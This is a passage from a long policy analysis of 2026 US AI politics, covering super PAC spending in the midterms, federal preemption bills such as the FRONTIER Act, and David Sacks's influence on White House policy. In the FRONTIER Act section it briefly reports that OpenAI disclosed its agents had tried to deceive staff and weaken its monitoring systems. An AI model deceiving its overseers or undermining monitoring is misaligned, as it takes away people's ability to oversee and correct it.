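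| Montana 1st, House | Aaron Flint (R) | American Mission: over $500,000 for; Guardrails Alliance also spent against him | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st, House | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future: $509,000 for, in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against, in the general election | Won the primary, lost the seat |
| Michigan, Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for | Lost |
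| Colorado 8th, House | Manny Rutinel (D) | You Can Push Back: $977,000 for, in the primary; Public First: $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| California, House | Scott Wiener (D) | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Alabama 2nd, House | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First: $960,000 for, in the primary | Won the primary, lost the seat |
| California 34th, House | Jimmy Gomez (D) | Guardrails Alliance: spent against him, and $300,000 for his opponent | Lost |

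Of the two, only Wiener was known for work on catastrophic risk, having written California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Rutinel helped design Colorado's law on AI discrimination. In Michigan, Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed, who advocates a federal AI agency.

NDTV Profit counted 41 winners in Leading the Future's 48 races, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. The best-known candidates whom AI groups spent money to defeat (Bores, Flint, Buckhout, Gomez, and Gabe Evans, who ran against Rutinel) all lost.

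### Why a high win rate proves little

A super PAC can reach almost any win rate by choosing easy races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a committee gives small sums to near-certain winners to reward their loyalty and improve its own record. Of the 171 contests in which crypto and AI super PACs spent money, White classed 105 as safe bets.

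Leading the Future could clearly have had 41 winners even if its money had no effect. Suppose, with invented odds, that a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance. It should expect about 43 winners (38.8 + 4) even if its advertisements don't change any votes.

Defeats can also give a misleading impression of what the spending achieved. The network sent much of its money to Graham in the final weeks because she was in trouble. She lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote, but might have done worse without the money. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar candidates who did and didn't receive such help, and there were few competitive races to compare. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

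Money probably matters more in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels and may not know the candidates. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries for roughly that reason. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, only one of the 28 candidates it had supported, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost by July. But many of the others were already favourites.

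The best case that election spending affected a race involves Public First, a pro-regulation group. It spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. In March she led a progressive challenger by a little over 1,000 votes, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). If just over 500 of her voters had switched sides, she would have lost. The spending could plausibly have swayed that many people, but so could many other things.

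### What voters were worried about

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Many Republicans would therefore have lost regardless of their donors' views on AI. A backlash against light regulation also doesn't explain why some Republicans backed by Public First lost.

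Many voters nevertheless cared about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about human extinction could have given the same answer.

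The evidence about data centres is much clearer. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. In South Carolina, the winner, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". People can oppose a data centre because of its noise, power demand or effect on the landscape. If they block it, the developer can train the same model somewhere else. Jobs were another common worry. People with these concerns could support strict regulation of the industry without also supporting the tests and limits that people who fear a catastrophe want.

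Some voters surely did have catastrophe in mind. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued in a commentary listed on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page that voters wanted a pause on AI itself and that the elections weren't really about data centres. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while they warned that their products might cause extinction. El-Sayed and Wiener showed that candidates can support strict rules for frontier models and still be elected. But both men also ran on many other issues in a very good year for Democrats, so their wins are weak evidence that voters chose them for supporting those rules.

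The elections also offer some evidence that the administration's favourite argument, the need to beat China, worked better in Washington than outside it. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). This is one strategist's impression, and voters' response doesn't show whether the argument is right.

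### Influence after the election

The networks may have cared less about who won than about how other politicians would react. Before the New York primary, White told NPR that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Election results would not show whether a legislator had quietly dropped a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign.

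The visible cases suggest the message didn't always work. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose safety bill the White House had called "unfixable", criticised AI super PACs during his campaign for the state senate and won in June. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received some of the group's largest sums, wants federal "guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, another Democrat it supported, is closer to its position and emphasises American competitiveness.

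Some donors had lost confidence before election day. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in October that he wouldn't give again. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million at the end of the campaign and plans to spend again in 2028.

The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans hold 44 seats, enough to block a bill if they vote together, so the network can still stop a strict federal law by keeping its current allies. But the national framework it wants also needs 60 votes.

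## What kind of preemption is Congress now considering?

The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without replacing those laws with any federal rule. Most of the 2026 proposals would impose some federal duties on AI developers in exchange for limiting states' power over them. By December, the two main House sponsors had not yet agreed on whether states should still be allowed to set stricter rules than Congress.

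| Proposal | Who must comply | Main federal measures | State laws displaced | Duration | State laws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, 20 March | Left to Congress | Child-safety measures, such as age checks and parental controls | Those at odds with a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Left to Congress | General laws protecting children |
| Great American AI Act draft, 4 June | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Safety plans, outside audits, incident reports | Laws specifically on developing AI models | 3 years | Laws on using AI; general laws |
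| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Model reports, safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No end date | General laws; rules for users of AI; protection of minors; state purchasing |
| Trahan's rewrite, 19 November | Frontier developers | The same, plus wider incident reports and audits of self-improving AI | Only those less protective than the bill | Full text unpublished | Stricter state laws |
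| Senate talks | Developers of "certain AI models" | Power to block unsafe models, with a right to go to court | No published terms | No published terms | No published terms |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Frontier developers | Outside evaluators, 72-hour warnings, court-ordered blocks | Some, including California's SB 53 | No end date reported | Wording under revision |

### From a framework to a freeze

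The White House framework is four pages of recommendations to Congress. States could keep enforcing general child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026). The White House warned Congress against vague content standards and "open-ended liability". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

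In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

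Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI had sued to block, and part of a law on watermarks. It also said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observed that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that those state laws would survive, but the sponsor's own document is better evidence.

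Two software trade groups supported the draft. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the freeze (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). As with the 2025 moratorium, states' wish to keep their own powers united opponents from both parties.

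Obernolte and Trahan then broke up the draft. Eleven bills, together containing most of it, cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules for the largest models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training as well as the original run. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then refined with another 2 × 10^25 would cross the threshold.

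Duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert law enforcement within 24 hours.
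- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also register with the department, publish and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and regularly report the risks from using its models internally.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports at least every six months.

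The annual auditor checks whether the company followed its safety plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. California's SB 53 has no check like the verifier's.

The verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring the public $50 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would expect a loss of $10 billion and approve the safeguards. Another who puts it at 10 per cent would expect a loss of $100 billion and reject them. The bill would therefore leave much of the argument about how dangerous AI is to the verifiers and the officials who license them.

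Critical incidents under the bill include loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken its monitoring systems. The bill would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report this behaviour if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

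The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

### What Section 9(b) would displace

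Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports. Its savings clauses preserve general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for those who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on how states buy and use AI. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because the training-data summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk.

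This is much narrower than the June freeze, but it has no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the sponsors meant to displace SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but those states could argue that duties already in their laws are not "new". The ban on state incident-reporting requirements covers any AI model, whereas the federal duty covers only models above 10^26 operations. Taken literally, the wording would stop a state from making a smaller developer report that it had lost control of a model, and federal law wouldn't require the report either.

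### Trahan's floor

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that uses floor preemption, which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal act does. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

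His hesitation is easy to understand. In a July summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. With a floor, companies would know the minimum requirements, but any state could add to them.

At a panel on 1 December, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested reducing this problem by having Congress match the strongest state protections (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States would then have less reason to add their own rules. Butler thought courts could resolve direct conflicts under ordinary legal principles. But a floor that high might lose the bill Republican votes.

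### One incident under three kinds of preemption

Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents, such as the theft of their best model's weights, to the state's AI office within 15 days of learning about them. The White House opposed the bill, and it never became law.

Under a full ban like the House moratorium of 2025, Utah couldn't enforce that deadline, and Congress would not have set one of its own. Unless some other law applied, the developer wouldn't have to disclose the theft.

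Section 9(b) would also displace Utah's deadline, but the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department by 4 March, twelve days sooner. Utah's attorney general could opt in to receive such reports and could sue a developer that failed to file one. Utah would probably be better informed about this theft than under its own law, but it couldn't require reports on a new kind of incident that Congress had left out.

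A floor might not preserve Utah's 15-day deadline either, since 15 days is weaker than 72 hours. If Utah shortened its deadline to 48 hours, the state rule would stand and the developer would have to tell Utah by 3 March.

A state law that kept the 15-day deadline but covered more kinds of incident would be harder to judge, because it would be weaker than the federal act on speed but stronger on scope. A judge might strike it down if comparing the laws as a whole, but uphold its coverage of the extra incidents if comparing them clause by clause. Trahan's final text needs to specify which comparison to make and who makes it.

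HB 286 would also have required some chatbot companies to publish child-protection plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) points out that Section 9's savings clause keeps state rules protecting minors, so this requirement could probably survive even without a floor.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Before the election, Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the government block models it considers unsafe, according to Reuters reporting quoted by Freedom Bunker. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz had led the Senate's 2025 attempt to stop state AI laws, so his willingness to discuss a federal power to block models is a considerable change. The reported terms don't cover what would happen to state laws.

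Anthropic's draft, which it circulated to a few congressional offices in October, was more cautious. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that a disaster on the scale SB 53 calls catastrophic was foreseeable and imminent.

The draft would also have displaced SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Lau and colleagues reported that Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

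Sacks later accused Anthropic's lobbyists of pushing for something different from what Amodei says in public, and the draft partly supports his claim. About six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei called for government authority to block both training and releases, which goes far beyond the draft. Anthropic may have changed its position in between. But a company that wanted to burden its competitors with regulation would be unlikely to choose such a lenient bill.

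### Sacks's case against an approval agency

Sacks mainly opposes requiring companies to get federal approval before they release a model. In August he called the "self" in one proposed self-regulatory body a "fig leaf", because the body would report to the government and approve models. He also compared it to a "DMV for AI" and called it a repackaged version of the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft, which he said take years to do so, according to Freedom Bunker.

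He added two objections in a September post, which Bolt reproduced. He wrote that AI companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" and don't need an approval process that replaces it. He also denied that METR, which tests AI agents, is independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Freedom Bunker reported that on the 7 November episode of *All-In*, he forecast that a federal AI department would turn to censorship and called it "100%" certain that Democrats would make a major push for AI legislation.

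His warning about delay applies to the agency that Abdul El-Sayed proposed in Michigan, and may apply to the Senate bill. It doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because a developer could publish its report and release the model on the same day. The FRONTIER Act also wouldn't replace product liability, since it leaves general laws in force, but it would give licensed verifiers immunity from most lawsuits.

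The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also makes censorship harder. It sets the same thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53, and the incident must involve weapons, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model evading control, so a false claim about a vaccine wouldn't qualify. Sacks could reply that an official might stretch the definition, and the bill's emergency powers give that argument some support. Until the secretary issued a final order, a developer could challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds, so a company facing up to 45 days without its main product might give in to almost any request.

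Officials could still intervene in release decisions if Congress rejected the bill. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, an arrangement Dean Ball called "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. It later asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported. Arnold and Bullock want a statute because, without one, officials have relied on improvised powers that give the company no due process.

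The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Someone who fears arbitrary control over AI could reasonably prefer that to the current arrangement. Officials who gave another reason, such as espionage, could still restrict a model under other laws.

Sacks's complaint about evaluators is fair as a general concern. The bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry, but each developer still hires its own verifier. At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote HB 286, raised the same problem about auditors. The government could instead assign a verifier to each company, but that would give officials more of the power that Sacks wants to keep from them.

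### Where the proposals stand

None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. The White House framework was still a request, and separate bills had replaced the June draft. None of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first, so Trahan will probably have to introduce her version as a new bill.

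The Senate negotiators had not published any text, and Anthropic was revising its draft. A House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the homeland security secretary order companies to slow, suspend or shut down AI products. Lieu has promised hearings under the new Democratic majority.

Democrats will need four Republican votes to pass any of these bills in the Senate. Trump can also veto a bill, and Democrats alone are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. So although they can refuse a federal ceiling on state laws, they need Republican support to enact a floor. Keith reported that Butler and Fiefia, at the December panel, both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia plans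 to bring his Utah bill back in the next session.

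## How much of the policy came from dismissing existential risk?

Sacks and his allies shaped several federal AI policies, but there is much less evidence that they did so because they thought extinction from AI unlikely. They could have had reasons unrelated to rogue AI, and the president could have dismissed that risk without their influence.

Agreeing with a policy is also different from influencing it. In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order, and he did so on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed the replacement with Sacks beside him and asked whether it would put America at the forefront. "Absolutely," Sacks replied, according to The Information. Sacks plainly approved, but Trump would probably have done the same without him.

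Better evidence of influence would be a text that one of these investors or executives wrote, a decision that changed after one of them stepped in, or a policy that lapsed when one of them left. Tying the policy to their dismissal of existential risk would also require some evidence that they would have advised differently if they had thought the danger was real.

### Who held the pen

Dean Ball has given the fullest insider's account of the AI Action Plan. He left the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in August 2025 and soon afterward gave Statecraft an interview, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He said that OSTP got the lead role within days of the inauguration and that he "personally held the pen" for most of the process. Agencies sent conflicting comments, and the drafter decides between them. Ball sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it,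 partly to avoid leaks. Other White House offices got the whole text about a month before its release.

By late April the draft was about 75 per cent the same as the published Plan, though Ball had joined only that month. He says he did most of the research before he arrived, but colleagues may also have written a good deal by then.

Three White House officials have disputed Ball's account, saying he exaggerated his role, according to a New York Post report cited by SmarterX. By then Ball had taken a job at OpenAI to help shape its frontier AI policy, and relations with his former colleagues were poor. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) quotes Emil Michael calling him AI's "supreme village idiot". Ball gave his account long before that quarrel, but he had just left his government job, and people in that position often make their old job sound important.

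Even if Ball wrote nearly all of the Plan, it may not reflect his own opinions. He said in a podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, *Navigating AI Policy*, 2025) that White House staff must carry out the president's vision even where they disagree with it. He described the drafting as looking for an approach that several political coalitions could accept, and Sacks had to sign the result. The Plan doesn't discuss losing control of AI, which fits Sacks's views, but Ball may also have left the subject out to avoid a dispute.

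Sacks's influence is easier to see in the December 2025 order against state AI laws. The leaked draft used his phrases and gave his position a role in most of the work. Nguyen, in *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, interpreted the draft as his bid to become the gatekeeper of American AI policy, so ambition might explain it as well as any view of the risk does. Still, the draft complained about a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. The signed order omits this complaint, but it is the best written evidence that a low estimate of the danger motivated a federal policy.

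### What the missing sixty days show

Political scientists often measure lobbying by comparing a draft rule with the final one. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites a well-known 2006 example by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. They examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules and found that only businesses' comments influenced the final text.

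The same comparison for the June 2026 testing order suggests that the industry did well. Companies wanted to cut the government's early access from 90 days to 14, and Trump settled on 30, so they got 60 days of the 76-day reduction they had asked for. Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* adds that industry officials had also wanted intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. A summary that companies received two days before the planned signing already gave the NSA the final say, so comparing the May draft with the June order would miss that success.

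Sacks's contribution is harder to judge. His phone call came just before Trump cancelled the signing, but Politico's sources also blamed the absence of several chief executives, and Axios reported that Trump himself wasn't keen on the draft. Ball thought Sacks had lost in the end, and called the signed order a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" inside the administration in posts collected in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

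Sacks probably helped to delay the order and shorten the window. But his stated worries were slower releases, Chinese competition and compulsory licensing, and the order dealt with hacking, which he accepts is a danger. According to the same newsletter, when the order seemed to have been abandoned, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks an AI disaster is likely, agreed that its testing system was probably worse than nothing. Opposition to this order is therefore poor evidence that somebody dismissed the risk.

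### After Sacks left his post

Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026, and Anthropic withheld Mythos in April. The White House then turned towards testing. The dates alone can't show which event contributed more to that change, because the two were so close together.

The people who took over are a better guide. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that influence had passed to a wider group, including Howard Lutnick, Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles. Wiles had rarely dealt with AI policy day to day, but she listened when Bessent warned that Mythos might endanger the financial system. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) also describes him as worried that the response to Mythos was too slow. These accounts suggest that the model drew powerful officials into AI policy, and Sacks's absence may have made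 it easier for them to prevail.

Preemption is a useful comparison because Mythos gave the White House no obvious reason to change its mind about state discrimination laws. The campaign against those laws had enough support inside the administration to continue after Sacks and Krishnan left. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked on preemption with both men, was "carrying the torch" for them.

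Sacks's departure is a weak test in any case, because he could still call the president. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to Trump. But his circle didn't always get its way. People in Washington mentioned Chamath Palihapitiya, another host of *All-In*, as a possible new AI czar, and Trump chose Jay Clayton.

Trump's language grew harsher after Sacks left. In September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to warnings about climate change, as Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports. Sacks repeated the "hoax" claim later that week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026). Sacks seems to have followed Trump in this instance, but he had been accusing safety groups of manufacturing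 fear since 2025 and may have helped give Trump the idea.

### What they wanted and did not get

The accelerationists lost most of the fights that Trump couldn't settle alone. The Senate rejected the moratorium, Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, and large states kept their laws on frontier models. The Commerce Department also failed to produce the list of "onerous" state laws that the threat to withhold broadband funds depended on.

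The White House also departed from the accelerationists' programme. In May 2026 Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI a "green light" to seek state AI regulation, despite Trump's order against state laws. Three weeks after Sacks warned Trump that voluntary reviews might lead to licensing, Lutnick demanded a licence for two Anthropic models. Sacks publicly defended that decision, so it may not have been a defeat for him.

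These men were most successful when they supplied arguments and drafts for something Trump already wanted. The cancelled signing in May is the strongest evidence that they could also change his mind, but he reversed himself again within two weeks.

### Influence before anyone writes a draft

Lobbyists may be most effective before there is any text to compare. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how companies could capture AI regulation, and 15 mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials think the problem is. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Sacks uses the term for companies that ask for strict rules.

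*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for this kind of influence in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, coding 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses for shared assumptions about AI. The hearings predate Trump's appointments, so they provide no evidence about Sacks. But the method could detect influence that a comparison of drafts can't, such as when everyone in a debate already calls AI a race with China and nobody needs to lobby for the phrase.

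*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, points to a shortage of AI experts in government. Regulators need current knowledge, and the companies that can provide it have a stake in what regulators decide. This fits Ball's account to Statecraft. He said that OSTP had about 25 or 30 people when he left, that he had heard it had roughly 150 under Biden, and that many officials had no settled way of thinking about AI. Someone who can answer quickly and confidently has a large advantage in such an office.

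Companies influence the research too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a prominent call for evidence-based policy and found that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed business affiliations. These studies make it more plausible that industry shaped federal policy. But companies can push for light rules whatever they think about extinction risk, and none of the studies measures what Sacks or Andreessen achieved.

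### Other explanations

Trump's own preferences explain more of the policy than anything else. He opposed Biden's order before the investors backed him, and he kept rejecting limits after Sacks left. The Los Angeles Times columnist suggests that he also needs the AI boom, because it supports economic growth and pension funds will soon hold shares in the largest AI companies. This is a reasonable guess about his motives. His preferences don't explain technical choices, such as which state laws to attack, so advisers had more say in those.

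Partisan reversal is most convincing as an explanation for January 2025, when Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. The AI Safety Institute was later renamed but kept most of its work, as one would expect if officials mainly objected to its association with Biden. Partisan reversal explains the campaign against state laws less well, since some of those laws came from Republican states.

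Free-market thinkers wanted to limit AI regulation before any of these appointments. Adam Thierer proposed a moratorium on such regulation in 2024, and Ball began his writing career at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball*. Their general distrust of early regulation doesn't depend on a view about extinction.

Donors and lobbyists gained access. When Trump appointed Sacks in December 2024, Fortune described him as one of the president-elect's most prominent Silicon Valley fundraisers. Meta's Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump official, spent much of 2026 pressing the company's case with officials, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. But the companies didn't all want the same thing. OpenAI supported the testing order that Sacks attacked, so the industry's money alone can't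 explain which companies Trump listened to.

Financial interest, competition with China and a sincere belief in light regulation usually lead to the same policy advice. Chip exports are an exception, because Nvidia profits from sales that may help China catch up. The administration loosened the export controls. Lee (2025), in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, concluded that officials treat China as a "useful bogeyman" until technology companies want to sell there. Officials had a strategic argument for the sales, but they gave commerce more weight here than their speeches about the race with China would suggest.

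### Fearing catastrophe and wanting one federal rule

Ball supports preemption because he takes the risk of dangerous models seriously. In a reply to Representative Trahan that the newsletter reproduces, he argued that developing frontier models is plainly interstate commerce, and that the technology's national-security and public-safety risks are a federal responsibility if anything is. The Revolving Door Project notes that preemption is also one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities. OpenAI's interest is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but he had worked on federal safety proposals long before the company hired him.

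Some supporters of overriding state AI laws also say they take catastrophic risk seriously. Anthropic, which often warns about catastrophe, wrote an October draft that would have displaced California's SB 53. Ted Cruz, who led the Senate's attempt to freeze state laws, said after the June order that Congress "must address catastrophic risk" without helping China or restricting speech. Both may want one strong federal rule instead of many state ones. Support for preemption is much stronger evidence of how someone views the danger when they offer no federal safeguards in exchange, as the House did in 2025.

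Dismissing extinction risk also leaves many decisions open, because people who reject the idea of rogue AI can still disagree about spying, fraud, child safety and exports. Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax, yet he asked companies to submit models for hacking tests and boasted of stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth led a group of officials who wanted tighter barriers around models like Mythos because they feared China might commandeer the models, according to Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, suspects companies of using safety to win rules that keep out competitors. He is still investigating them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

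### A grade for each policy

The table grades two claims about each policy. "Well supported" means documents or several consistent accounts support the claim. "Plausible" means the evidence fits both the claim and another explanation, and "unsupported" means no specific evidence supports it.

| Policy | Sacks and his allies shaped it | Dismissing existential risk was a cause | Main reason for the grades |
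|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Trump had promised it in 2023 and gave other reasons |
| Vance's Paris speech | Plausible | Unsupported | He used some of their arguments but never discussed extinction |
| AI Action Plan | Well supported | Plausible | Sacks and Kratsios signed it; it makes no provision for slowing down |
| Ten-year moratorium | Plausible | Plausible | Sacks backed it; Thierer proposed it partly to stop frontier safety laws |
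| December 2025 order on state laws | Well supported | Plausible | The draft called catastrophic risk speculative; the signed order didn't |
| Opposition to Utah's safety bill | Plausible | Plausible | The White House offered no amendments, but it fought other AI bills too |
| Looser chip exports to China | Plausible | Unsupported | Sacks argued for them on commercial and strategic grounds |
| Cut from 90 to 30 days, June 2026 | Well supported | Unsupported | The order covered hacking, and some people who fear catastrophe disliked it |
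| Refusal of binding rules, September 2026 | Plausible | Well supported | Trump himself gave the "hoax" as a reason |
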